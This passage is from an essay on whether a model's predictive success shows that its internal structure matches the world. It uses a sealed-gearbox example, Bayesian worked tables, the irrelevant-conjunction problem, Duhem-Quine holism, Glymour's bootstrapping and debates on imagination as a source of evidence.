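# How predictive success can fail to show that an internal model matches the structure of the world

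## Predicting well and having the right structure: what the two mean

An internal model is something inside a person or machine that represents part of the world and that the person or machine uses to predict what will happen there. An example is a driver's sense of the roads between home and work. A model predicts well if its predictions come true, and it has the right structure if the parts it posits, and the relations among them, match parts and relations in the world. The two often go together, and people readily infer the right structure from a run of good predictions. Philosophers, psychologists and builders of computer simulations have studied when that inference holds.

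*Gears vs Behavior* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a simple case of a model that predicts well without having the right structure. A closed gearbox has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and the task is to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. Wentworth imagines a public competition in which the organisers record hundreds of thousands of rotations, give entrants 70 per cent of the data and keep the rest for scoring. Several of the top teams then combine their entries into one large statistical predictor, which is extremely accurate even though nothing in it corresponds to a gear. Wentworth also compares two gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, that turn the wheel in exactly the same way for every turn of the crank. The predictor fits both equally well, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

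A little arithmetic shows why the boxes behave alike. Suppose the gears stand in a single line, each meshing with the next, and have $N_1, N_2, \dots, N_k$ teeth. Each meshing pair reverses the direction of rotation and multiplies the speed by the ratio of the two tooth counts. Multiply along the line and all the middle counts cancel, which leaves

$$\text{wheel speed} = (-1)^{k-1}\,\frac{N_1}{N_k} \times \text{crank speed}.$$

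If the crank's gear has 20 teeth and the wheel's has 40, a train of three gears and a train of five both turn the wheel at half the crank's speed and in the same direction.

The box's behaviour does reveal something about its inside. *Gears in understanding*, an essay on a similar box, points out that if the mechanism is simple, the direction in which the last gear turns shows whether the number of gears is odd or even. Wentworth adds that if the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, not on what it did earlier, the box probably contains no sizeable flywheel. But turning the crank can never show whether there are three gears or five. Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" only if it could get all the visible behaviour right and still be proved false by opening the box.

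### Models in the head

The idea that people carry working models of the world owes much to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He broke prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into outside events. An engineer does this when calculating the strength of a bridge and then building it. Machines can go through the same steps. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys on levers to add together oscillations of various frequencies and so reproduces the rise and fall of the tide at a given place.

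Craik defined a model as a physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, by which he meant that it works in the same way in the aspects under consideration. The tide predictor, for example, adds oscillations, as in effect the sea does, but none of its pulleys stands for water or a coastline. Craik accepted that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. His definition is awkward here, because a predictor that shared no relations with its target would not count as a model at all. Under the broader usage adopted at the start, an internal model is whatever does the predicting, and whether its structure matches the world's is left to be found out. Philosophers who follow Craik tend to link structural similarity with prediction. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis, takes from him the views that mental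 models exploit structural similarity to their targets and that their core function is prediction.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird turned mental models into a theory of reasoning. In *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), he argues that people reason by envisaging possibilities, and that their models are as far as possible "iconic", meaning that a model's structure corresponds to the structure of what it represents. For example, a person might be told that object A is to the left of B, C is to the right of B, D is in front of A, and E is in front of C. They can form a layout with A, B and C in a row and with D and E in front of the two ends. This layout shows that D is to the left of E, a relation that the description didn't state.

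An iconic model corresponds to the situation its holder has in mind, which may not be the actual situation. *What are mental models?*, an overview of the theory, lists real, imaginary and hypothetical situations among those a model can represent. It compares a model to an architect's blueprint, which must be coherent but may show a building that is never built. Johnson-Laird gives an example in which Al and Ben are blood relatives, and so are Ben and Cath. Asked whether Al and Cath are also blood relatives, many people say yes because they picture a typical line of descent, which fits everything they were told. But Al and Cath could be Ben's parents and not be related by blood, so the family people picture may be the wrong one.

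### When structure matches

A model can match the structure of the world while leaving out most of the detail. *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, an essay on how accurate beliefs come about, describes a company that photographs the streets of New York and draws a street map from the pictures. The map can be accurate even though it omits nearly all the information in the photographs. The essay's question is what "accurate" means in that case. One reader replied with the algebraic concept of a homomorphism, a mapping from one structure to another that may merge elements, and so lose detail, but preserves relations. For example, a topographic map leaves out almost everything about a landscape, but wherever it shows one point above another, that point is higher in the landscape too.

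The definition needs a list of chosen relations and a mapping $h$ that assigns things in the world to parts of the model. The structures match when a chosen relation holds between two parts of the model exactly when it holds between the things that $h$ assigns to them. On a street map, for example, $h$ assigns every kerb, lane and paving stone of a street to a single line, and the chosen relation is "meets at a junction". The map matches if two lines cross exactly when the streets they represent meet. It can leave out the colour of the houses because colour is not on the list, but showing a junction that does not exist would break the match even if the rest of the map were accurate.

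Whether a model has "the right structure" depends on which relations are being compared. For example, a diagram of an underground railway can show the stations in the right order but the distances between them wrongly. The mapping between the model and the world must also be chosen on independent grounds. The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that if any mapping is allowed, almost any large enough collection of things will match almost any structure.

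### Outputs, states and causal workings

A street map is static, but most things worth predicting change over time. Simulation theorists have defined what it means for a model to agree with a changing system. In *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts*, Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000) distinguish a system's behaviour (the relation between its input and output histories) from its internal structure. They illustrate the levels of description with a forest whose inputs are lightning, rain and wind, and whose output is smoke. Someone who offers a model of this forest might be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

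The weakest claim is that the model's outputs agree with the system's. A model of forest fires meets this standard if, given the same weather, it produces the same record of smoke as the forest, within some tolerance. Observers who log only lightning and smoke will find that one bolt starts a major fire and a similar bolt on another day starts a fire that soon dies, depending on whether the vegetation was dry. In *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation*, Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002) call agreement between outputs "replicative validity" when it holds over all the experiments possible under stated conditions. They say a model has "predictive validity" if it can also predict behaviour nobody has yet seen, which requires the modeller to start it in a state that corresponds to the system's.

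A stronger claim is that the states agree. A state is a summary of the past that, under a given model, suffices to determine the chances of everything that follows. In the forest example, a bolt that strikes dry, unburned woodland leaves it burnt, and a second bolt then does nothing, since little remains to burn. If the woodland was wet, the first bolt causes no major fire but dries the vegetation out, and the second bolt sets it ablaze. For the states to agree, the model has to pass through counterparts of "wet", "dry" and "burnt" in step with the forest. Write $\delta(s,x)$ for the state that follows state $s$ under input $x$ in the forest, and $\delta'$ for the same thing in the model. The requirement is then

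$$h(\delta(s,x)) = \delta'(h(s),x),$$

along with the condition that corresponding states give the same output. In words, letting the forest take a step and then finding the counterpart leads to the same place as finding the counterpart first and letting the model take the step.

The strongest claim is that the causal workings agree. Zeigler and colleagues describe the forest at this level as a grid of cells, each coupled to its neighbours. For the workings to agree, every cell in the model must correspond to a patch of the forest and affect its neighbours as that patch affects the patches around it. Such a model should also correctly predict the effect of an intervention, in which someone sets a quantity from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. If a crew soaks one patch of ground, the fire in the model should stop where the fire in the forest does.

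Zeigler and Sarjoughian use "structural validity" to cover both agreement of states and agreement of components. The gearbox example is a reason to separate the two. If the gears are rigid and mesh without slack, the angle of the crank determines the angle of every other gear, so that angle is the complete state of either box. The three-gear box and the five-gear box therefore agree in both their outputs and their states. They differ only in their components, which someone could discover by trying to take hold of a fourth gear, since only the five-gear box has one.

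Anyone who knows the components can go down this ladder by calculating the states and the outputs. Going up is harder because, as Zeigler and colleagues note, many higher-level descriptions can correspond to the same lower-level one. A detailed model still needs to be checked. Zeigler and Sarjoughian warn that a very detailed model can be badly wrong simply because some of its finely resolved components work differently from the real ones.

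Many users need only a model's predictions. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, distinguishes whether a model mimics the world well enough for its stated purpose from how far to trust inferences about the real system based on the model's results. A fire service that only wants to know where smoke will appear tomorrow can judge a model by its outputs alone, at least while the forest and its management stay the same. Wentworth's warning about that condition comes from economics, where Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical regularities can fail once a government changes policy to exploit them.

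### Where the parts came from

Models also differ in origin. The competition entry is a model fitted to data. Its makers adjusted a general-purpose form until its outputs matched the record, so it has whatever parts helped the fit. Other models are derived from knowledge that people already accept for other reasons. For example, Newton's laws of motion imply that a spinning gyroscope supported at one end will swing round instead of falling. *Gears in understanding* uses this result because most people find it bizarre even when they expect it. An imagined model has parts and relations that someone made up, without observing them or fitting them to observations. Someone who has never seen inside the gearbox but decides that it holds three gears has an imagined model of it.

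Real cases often mix these origins. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but definite biases. Wentworth recounts how E. T. Jaynes explained them in a 1979 paper. Jaynes knew that dice are roughly cubes and that the hollowed-out pips take slightly more material from the high-numbered faces than from the low ones. He also imagined how someone might have made these particular dice, and guessed that the last cut would be the hardest to get even, which would leave one axis a little longer or shorter than the other two. When he then turned to the data, he found that a short axis between the 3 and the 4 on the white die, together with the effect of the pips, accounted for all of that die's recorded bias. The short axis began as a guess about how the die was made, but it is also a claim about a physical object, which anyone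 who found the die could check with calipers.

An imagined model can therefore be true, and it can also be precise. *Gears in understanding* proposes ways to tell how tightly the parts of a model depend on one another, such as asking whether someone who forgot one value could work it out again from the rest. The essay treats this as a property of the model alone, separate from accuracy, so an invented mechanism can do very well on such tests.

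### The question

Suppose the person who imagined three gears predicts that the wheel will turn the same way as the crank, and it does. What has that person learned about the gears? More generally, what does anyone learn about the parts of an imagined model when its predictions come true?

"Learned" can mean here that evidence has confirmed a hypothesis or that the hypothesis has been corroborated. Evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$ when it raises the probability of $H$, so that $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. Corroboration is the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a hypothesis's record of surviving tests that could have refuted it, and a degree of corroboration is not a probability.

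In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes explained magnetism, fire and much else by particles too small to perceive, and near the end of the book he considered whether the success of such explanations proves them true. He allowed that it is enough to explain what imperceptible things might be like, even if their actual nature is different. He then compared his principles to the key of a coded letter. A reader whose key turns a long document into sense could in theory have the wrong key, but Descartes thought this hardly credible, and he argued that false principles could scarcely have fitted so many phenomena into a coherent pattern. Zeigler (1976) raised the same question about simulations in *The Hierarchy of System Specifications and the Problem of Structural Inference*. Testing compares the model's behaviour with that of the real system, so it cannot directly validate the model's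 structure, and Zeigler asked whether even infinitely many such comparisons could establish that a model represents the mechanism at work.

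## How a successful prediction spreads belief over a model's parts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer to the question about the imagined gears. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, the rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. Now write the rule for two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and divide one equation by the other. $P(E)$ cancels, which leaves the odds form of the rule:

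$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The odds after the evidence $E$ equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If $E$ was equally probable under both hypotheses, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however surprising $E$ was.

Strictly, only statements have probabilities, and a model isn't a statement. Weisberg argues in *Validating Idealized Models* that evidence confirms a hypothesis about how a model relates to the world, not the model itself. So "the probability of M" is short for the probability that the parts and relations in model M match those in the box.

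### A worked example

Let M be the model with three gears and R a rival with five gears that gives the same predictions. M has a prior of 0.01 and R a prior of 0.04. The remaining 0.95 covers everything else that might be in the box. Each test checks a prediction of where the wheel will stop after a new turn of the crank. The probability of success is 0.9 under either M or R, which allows for an occasional misreading, and 0.1 under everything else. Successes are independent given each hypothesis, so someone who knew which hypothesis was true would learn nothing about the next test from past successes.

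After one success, multiply each prior by its likelihood. This gives 0.009 for M, 0.036 for R and 0.095 for the rest, which add up to 0.14. M's new probability is 0.009 divided by 0.14, or about 0.064. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Successes | M (three gears) | R (five gears) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.257 | 0.679 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.648 | 0.190 |
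| 3 | 0.195 | 0.780 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.0003 |

After five turns of the crank, M is twenty times as probable as it was before the first. Further successes will not raise its probability above 0.2, because the odds of M to R stay at 1 to 4. The successful predictions have confirmed what M and R share, which is an odd number of gears in a line with the right ratio between the first and the last. The probability that one of the two models is right has therefore risen from 0.05 to more than 0.999.

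M's ceiling is its own prior divided by the total prior of all the hypotheses that predict as well as it does. The ceiling therefore depends on what "everything else" contains. Giving that whole group a likelihood of 0.1 treats it as a single hypothesis, but it covers many mechanisms. If 0.05 of its 0.95 prior belonged to arrangements of belts and pulleys that also predict with probability 0.9, M's ceiling would be 0.01 divided by 0.10, or 0.10. There may also be equally predictive mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

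Even a small difference in likelihood would eventually separate M from R. If R gave each success a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, every success would multiply the odds of M to R by 1.125. Twenty successes in a row would move those odds from 4 to 1 against M to about 2.6 to 1 in its favour.

Two ecological models that Weisberg describes show both situations. Before people settled central Europe extensively, beech forest covered much of it, with patches of trees of other species and ages. Wissel's model (1992) divides such a forest into cells that pass from open ground through pioneer trees and mixed woodland to mature beech. When an old beech falls, the beech to its north is suddenly exposed to strong sun and may die. This rule produces a patchy forest even from a random starting arrangement. BEFORE, a model by Rademacher and colleagues (2004), adds tree crowns, storms and four height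 layers, and it also produces patches. To the extent that both models predict patches, finding them in a natural forest gives no reason to prefer one model over the other. Evidence about storms might give such a reason, because in BEFORE storm damage synchronises neighbouring patches but not the forest as a whole. Wissel's model contains no storms, so it can't predict this effect.

### Parts that play no role in the prediction

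M consists of $H$, the hypothesis it shares with R, and an extra claim, $X$, that there are three gears. Many models have this form, with one part that yields the predictions and another that is not needed for them. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjuncts, or the tacking problem, because $X$ is "tacked" onto $H$.

The problem first arose for the hypothetico-deductive account of confirmation, on which $E$ confirms $H$ if $E$ follows logically from $H$ together with background knowledge. If $E$ follows from $H$, it also follows from $H$ combined with any other claim. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, gives the example of Halley's comet, whose return in 1758 confirmed Newton's theory of gravitation. On the hypothetico-deductive account, the return also confirmed the conjunction of Newton's theory and Coulomb's law,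 which concerns electric charges. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, illustrate the problem with a conversation between two scientists. Dr. Hardwork has confirmed a hypothesis after a difficult experiment. Dr. Cheap replies that the result was equally expected if both Hardwork's hypothesis and one of Cheap's own are true, and claims equal support for the pair.

Confirmation in the Bayesian sense, as a rise in probability, does not remove the problem. Suppose that $X$ leaves the probability of $E$ given $H$ unchanged, so that $P(E \mid H \,\&\, X) = P(E \mid H)$. Then

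$$\frac{P(H \,\&\, X \mid E)}{P(H \,\&\, X)} = \frac{P(E \mid H \,\&\, X)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}.$$

The outer equalities are Bayes' rule and the middle one is the assumption about $X$. $E$ therefore multiplies the probability of "$H$ and $X$" by the same factor as the probability of $H$. In the worked example, the first success multiplies the probabilities of $H$, M ("$H$ and $X$") and R ("$H$ and not $X$") by about 6.4.

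The claim $X$ gains nothing if it is independent of $E$, meaning that the probability of both together is the product of their separate probabilities. In that case

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(X \,\&\, E)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(X)\,P(E)}{P(E)} = P(X).$$

Coulomb's law is presumably independent of the comet's return in this way. Fitelson's definition of an irrelevant conjunct requires $X$ to be independent of $H$, of $E$ and of their conjunction, so $E$ never raises the probability of a conjunct that meets it.

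The derivation of the equal factors used a weaker assumption, which allows $X$ to become more probable if it was already linked with $H$. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, illustrate such a link with coin tosses. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. Let $H$ be that it has two heads, $E$ that the first toss lands heads and $X$ that the second toss will. Given $H$, learning $X$ makes no difference to the probability of $E$. Yet $E$ raises the probability of $X$ from 3/4 to 5/6, because $E$ supports $H$ and $H$ makes $X$ certain. People learn about the future from the past in this way, and the same can happen with gears. If few of the other possible mechanisms contain exactly three gears, the claim that there are three becomes more probable as gear trains in general do, but it does not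 become more probable relative to the claim that there are five.

Bayesians hold that evidence can confirm a model without confirming everything the model implies. They reject the opposing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) calls the special consequence condition and says Carl Hempel defended in the 1940s. Combined with tacking, that principle has an absurd result, which *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) spells out. If $E$ confirms $H$, it confirms "$H$ and $X$", and since "$H$ and $X$" implies $X$, it would confirm $X$ too, whatever $X$ was. Carnap proved that evidence can even confirm a conjunction without confirming either part, a result cited in Maher's *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (2004). For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and reveals only that they landed alike, the probability that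 both landed heads rises from 1/4 to 1/2, but the probability of heads on each coin stays at 1/2.

If a model is highly probable, each of its parts must be too, even though a rise in the model's probability doesn't have to raise the probability of every part. This is because a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its conjuncts. If evidence raised M's probability to 0.95, every part of M would have a probability of at least 0.95. But the evidence raises M's probability only to 0.20, which guarantees very little about the gears.

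### How Bayesians have replied

Most Bayesians who see a problem here accept that $E$ confirms "$H$ and $X$" but argue that it confirms $H$ more strongly. John Earman made this reply in 1992, measuring confirmation as the probability after the evidence minus the probability before. Roger Rosenkrantz showed that when $H$ implies $E$, the gain for "$H$ and $X$" is the gain for $H$ multiplied by $P(X \mid H)$. The same formula holds in the worked example, where the first success adds about 0.27 to the probability of $H$ and about 0.054, a fifth as much, to that of M.

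Fitelson objected that Earman's result applies to any $X$, including one that is highly relevant to $H$ and $E$, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with irrelevant additions. He added the assumption that $X$ is irrelevant and proved that $E$ then supports $H \,\&\, X$ less than it supports $H$, even when $H$ doesn't imply $E$. Hawthorne and Fitelson later showed that the proof needs only the weaker assumption that $P(E \mid H \,\&\, X) = P(E \mid H)$, provided that $H$ doesn't already make $X$ certain.

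These proofs depend on how one measures confirmation. They work for the difference measure and for the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of $E$ if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. That ratio is 9 for $H$ and about 6.8 for M. The proofs fail if one divides the new probability by the old, since the result is 6.4 for both. Maher considers this a serious weakness, because that measure has respected defenders. He also objects that the replies only soften the conflict with intuition, and he thinks the intuition is wrong. When someone tosses a fair coin twice, learning that the first toss landed heads raises the probability of two heads from 1/4 to 1/2. The first toss has no bearing on the second, but Maher sees nothing odd in saying that the evidence supports the conjunction.

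Crupi and Tentori found that if tacking on $X$ reduces the credit for a success, it may also reduce the blame for a failure. If the first prediction in the worked example had failed, the probability of $H$ would have fallen from 0.05 to about 0.006 and that of M from 0.01 to about 0.001. On the difference measure, $H$ loses 0.044 but M loses only 0.009, so Dr. Cheap could protect a failing hypothesis by adding irrelevant claims to it. Crupi and Tentori showed that each of eight standard measures either has this flaw or fails to reduce the credit for a success.

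Crupi and Tentori prefer a measure they call $Z$, which expresses a rise in probability as a share of the distance to certainty and a fall as a share of the distance to zero. On this measure, the first success takes $H$ 29 per cent of the way from 0.05 to 1 and M only about 5 per cent of the way from 0.01 to 1. A first failure would take each of them 88 per cent of the way to zero, so the extra claim would not reduce the blame. One could instead accept that irrelevant additions weaken blame as well as credit. Their main argument against this is that evidence which refutes $H$ outright refutes "$H$ and $X$" just as completely.

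*Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* agrees with the philosopher Clark Glymour that this line of reply scarcely solves the real problem. The choice of measure matters little to someone who wants to know about the gears, because each measure grades the same change in probability and none of them alters the odds between three gears and five. The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers offered a more direct answer for the hypothetico-deductive account. He accepted that $E$ confirms the conjunction but added that, taken separately, only $H$ gets any support.

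### Credit and blame in groups

So far we have treated $H$ as a single hypothesis that yields predictions by itself, but real hypotheses seldom do. To work out where the wheel will stop, we need the tooth counts of the first and last gears, the assumption that the gears don't slip, and some confidence in the instrument that measures the wheel. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that physicists can test hypotheses only in groups, a view known as confirmational holism.

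Duhem was mainly concerned with failed predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his example of Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite, and Foucault found that it travels faster in air. Many people thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that it showed only that there was an error somewhere among the propositions from which Newton and his followers had derived the speed. The error might be the claim that light consists of particles, or it might be some assumption about how water acts on them. Duhem believed that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the effort.

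Astronomers have faced the same choice twice with Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

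Bayes' rule can divide blame between a hypothesis and an assumption, but only if both have priors. Suppose that a hypothesis, $H$, has a probability of 0.9 and an independent auxiliary assumption, $A$, has a probability of 0.6. The predicted result, $E$, is certain if both are true and has an even chance otherwise. When $E$ fails to occur, $H$ drops only to about 0.78, while $A$ drops to about 0.13. Most of the blame falls on the assumption because it had the lower prior, and swapping the priors would shift most of the blame to $H$. When $E$ does occur, $H$ rises to about 0.94 and $A$ to about 0.74. Both earn credit because the prediction needed both. How much credit each part gets depends on the priors and on how probable $E$ would have been if that part were false, which is hard to establish for a past theory whose users never separated its assumptions.

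In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's view from physics to all knowledge. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. If someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none, they can give up that belief or revise their beliefs about what brick looks like, which street they are on, or whether they are hallucinating. Quine thought some of these revisions were more reasonable than others. He said people prefer the one that disturbs the fewest central beliefs and leaves the simplest overall account. But he regarded these preferences as pragmatic, so on his view experience alone does not determine which belief to give up.

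Logic alone also puts hardly any limit on which hypotheses a success can confirm. For any hypothesis and any observation consistent with it, we can add the auxiliary assumption "if the hypothesis is true, this observation will occur". The observation then follows, so on the simplest hypothetico-deductive account it confirms the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Confirmation* points out that defenders of the particle theory of light could have used this move. As the wave theory's successes accumulated, many of them adjusted their auxiliary assumptions until the same facts followed from the particle theory too. But they did not present these adjustments as successes, and it was clear at the time that they were repairing weaknesses. Duhem himself held that pure logic "is not the only rule for our judgments".

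### Glymour's bootstrapping

Holism seems to go further than scientific practice does. Glymour's *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* starts from the premise that scientists often credit or blame a fragment of a theory for a result, instead of the whole. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Glymour had tried to find structural rules that would explain at least part of how they do this. Under his proposal, called bootstrapping, evidence confirms a hypothesis relative to a theory. Scientists use parts of the theory to calculate the quantities in the hypothesis from observed values, then check whether those quantities satisfy the hypothesis. The test counts only if different observed values, put through the same calculation, would have contradicted the hypothesis.

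For example, the pressure of a fixed amount of gas times its volume equals a constant, $k$, times its temperature, according to the gas law. No instrument measures $k$ directly, but one can measure the pressure, volume and temperature and use the law to calculate it. One can then change the conditions, measure again, and check whether $k$ comes out the same. This is called "bootstrapping" because the law is used to calculate a value for its own test. The law can still fail that test if the two values of $k$ differ.

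For the gearbox, the method assigns support as one would want. The wheel's direction depends on whether the number of gears is odd or even, so observing the direction tests the claim that the number is odd. But one can't calculate the exact number of gears or the tooth counts of the middle gears from the crank and the wheel, so on this account a successful prediction doesn't support those parts of the model.

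Christensen, in *Glymour on evidential relevance* (1983), showed that Glymour's rules also let evidence confirm claims to which it is clearly irrelevant. Suppose a theory about a batch of gearboxes claims that every wheel turns in the same direction as its crank and that every box has a ruby sealed inside. It follows that a box in the batch contains a ruby exactly when its wheel turns with the crank. Someone who sees a wheel turn with its crank can use that consequence to "calculate" that the box contains a ruby, and count this as an instance in favour of the claim about rubies. The test has the form the rules require, because a wheel turning the other way would have counted against the claim, but the direction of the wheel is no evidence of whether the box contains a ruby.

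Glymour revised his account in response to such criticism. According to *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative*, he had originally let a hypothesis serve as an assumption in its own test, which others later called "macho-bootstrapping", but he now allowed only other hypotheses as assumptions. This doesn't obviously exclude the rubies example, because the claim linking the rubies to the wheels is not the one under test. Christensen (1990), in *The irrelevance of bootstrapping*, argued that the revision failed completely and that any similar one must fail too. *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* (1995) proposes a further condition, based on Glymour's remarks about the variety of evidence, and argues that it avoids Christensen's counterexamples. It also reports that Earman and Aron Edidin instead blamed the counterexamples on a failure to analyse background knowledge.

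Background knowledge seems to make the difference in the ruby example. A person who had opened many boxes from the same workshop, and had found rubies in exactly those whose wheels turned with the crank, could reasonably treat a turning wheel as a sign of a ruby. Someone who had simply made up the theory would have no such reason, even though the calculation would be the same.

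## Models built from imagination and the tests their makers choose

The worked example gave the three-gear model a prior of 0.01 and left open where the model came from. The model's owner might have looked inside a similar box last year, or might have made the gears up. The wheel turns the same way in either case, so it isn't obvious that the model's origin should matter.

Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which people weigh the evidence for it. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in 1938. Kinberg and Levy, in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, describe the tradition associated with this distinction, which holds that imagination at most supplies candidate ideas and that people should then judge them on the evidence, whatever their source. The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who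 recalled that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The evidence for the ring came instead from counting compounds. If the six hydrogen atoms of benzene sit at equivalent places around a ring, replacing one of them with chlorine should give a single compound and replacing two should give three different ones, which is what chemists found.

A model's origin matters most when the tests can't distinguish the model from its rivals. In Bayes' rule, that origin can affect the prior. Suppose a mechanic has opened many boxes from the same factory and found three gears four times as often as five. Her priors for M (three gears) and R (five) are 0.04 and 0.01, the reverse of those in the worked example. After enough successful predictions, M has a probability of about 0.8 for her and 0.2 for the person who made the gears up, and further turns of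 the crank never bring those probabilities closer. If each success had favoured M by even the small factor of 1.125 used earlier, sixty successes would have raised M's probability above 99 per cent for both of them.

How high a prior an imagined model deserves depends on how good people are at imagining things of that kind.

### Imagination as evidence

Stuart (2019), in *Towards a dual process epistemology of imagination*, describes imagination as an ability to interact mentally with objects that aren't present to the senses. People use it to answer ordinary factual questions. Myers, in *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*, gives the example of someone sharing a bottle of wine who imagines pouring two more glasses to judge whether enough is left. Philosophers have traditionally denied that imagining something this way gives people any reason to believe anything about the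 world. Wittgenstein's reason was that imagining is subject to the will. People can imagine almost anything they like, whereas what they see depends on what is there.

Kind (2016), in *Imagining Under Constraints*, replies that people who are free to imagine anything can still hold themselves to the facts. She proposes two constraints, as Myers explains. The reality constraint requires the imaginer to capture the world as it is. The change constraint requires the imaginer to follow the logical consequences of any imagined change to the world. In the wine example, the imaginer has to start with the right amount of wine and the right size of glass, then lower the level in the bottle by one glassful for each glass. Kind's best cases are the inventor Nikola Tesla and the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who both reported extraordinary powers of visual imagination. In an abstract on the website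 of the Centre for the Study of Perceptual Experience, she argues that their imaginings justified new ideas as well as generating them.

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson expects natural selection to have favoured an imagination that develops scenarios realistically by default, because one that filled the mind with wildly unlikely scenarios would be almost as bad as none. He thinks imagination can help test ideas as well as discover them. In *Reclaiming the imagination* (2010), he points out that scientists often test a conjecture with a mathematical model, and that choosing the model may involve imagining how things would go if the conjecture were true. He also thinks imagination remains useful to people who have knowledge. In Big Think's *Essential Imagination*, he observes that people rarely know an explicit formula for what to do in a complex situation, and have to think through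 the possibilities.

Experiments on simple physics give mixed results about how reliable imagination is. Kinberg and Levy cite a classic result about an object shot out of a curved tube. Many people, including some who have studied physics, expect the object to keep curving, but it travels straight once it leaves the tube. In a study of collisions by Todd and Warren (1982), people judged which of two objects was heavier. When both objects were moving, they were right up to 95 per cent of the time in some conditions. When one object was stationary at first, they sometimes scored below 30 per cent, because they tended to overestimate the mass of the one that moved first. Myers describes an experiment in which imagination helped. People judged whether a narrow or a wide glass of water has to tilt further before it spills, and those told to imagine tilting the glasses did better than those who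 weren't. Errors also shrink when the problem has a familiar setting. These results don't support any single figure for the reliability of imagination, but they do suggest that a person who has handled many gearboxes deserves more trust than one who hasn't.

The evolutionary argument also has a gap. Levy and Kinberg, in *Knowledge via the Imagination*, point out that an animal may do well to flee from every rustle in the bushes even if most are harmless, because missing one predator is worse than fleeing needlessly many times. If imagination evolved under similar pressures, it could be useful without being accurate.

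Their main objection to Kind is a dilemma. If someone like Tesla reaches a true conclusion by explicitly following sound principles, the principles justify the conclusion. Imagination is only where the inference takes place, and nobody calls the result of a sum done on paper "knowledge via paper". If the imaginer isn't following such principles, the only support left for the conclusion is the claim that imagination is generally reliable, which the experiments put in doubt. Spaulding takes a similar line in *Imagination Through Knowledge*, and Myers quotes her as holding that imaginings need support from background knowledge and ordinary reasoning.

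Defenders answer that imagination can add to what we know. Myers argues that a mental image represents relations without extra work, as when Johnson-Laird's reader pictures objects A to E laid out and sees that D is to the left of E. A sceptic can reply that the description already implied this relation. Rijken (2024), in *Science and Imagination*, takes the middle position that imagination isn't a basic source of knowledge but does give people some knowledge they couldn't otherwise reach. Stuart (2020), in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, rejects the search for constraints on imagination altogether, arguing that any proposed set rules out too much or too little.

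None of these positions gives much support to the imagined gears. The wine drinker can see the bottle, but the person outside the gearbox can meet only one of Kind's constraints. They can correctly work out that if there are three gears in a line, the wheel turns the same way as the crank. They can't start from the box as it is, because they don't know what is in it. Their imagining can therefore justify the conditional statement, but not the belief that there are three gears.

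### An imagined cut in Wolf's dice

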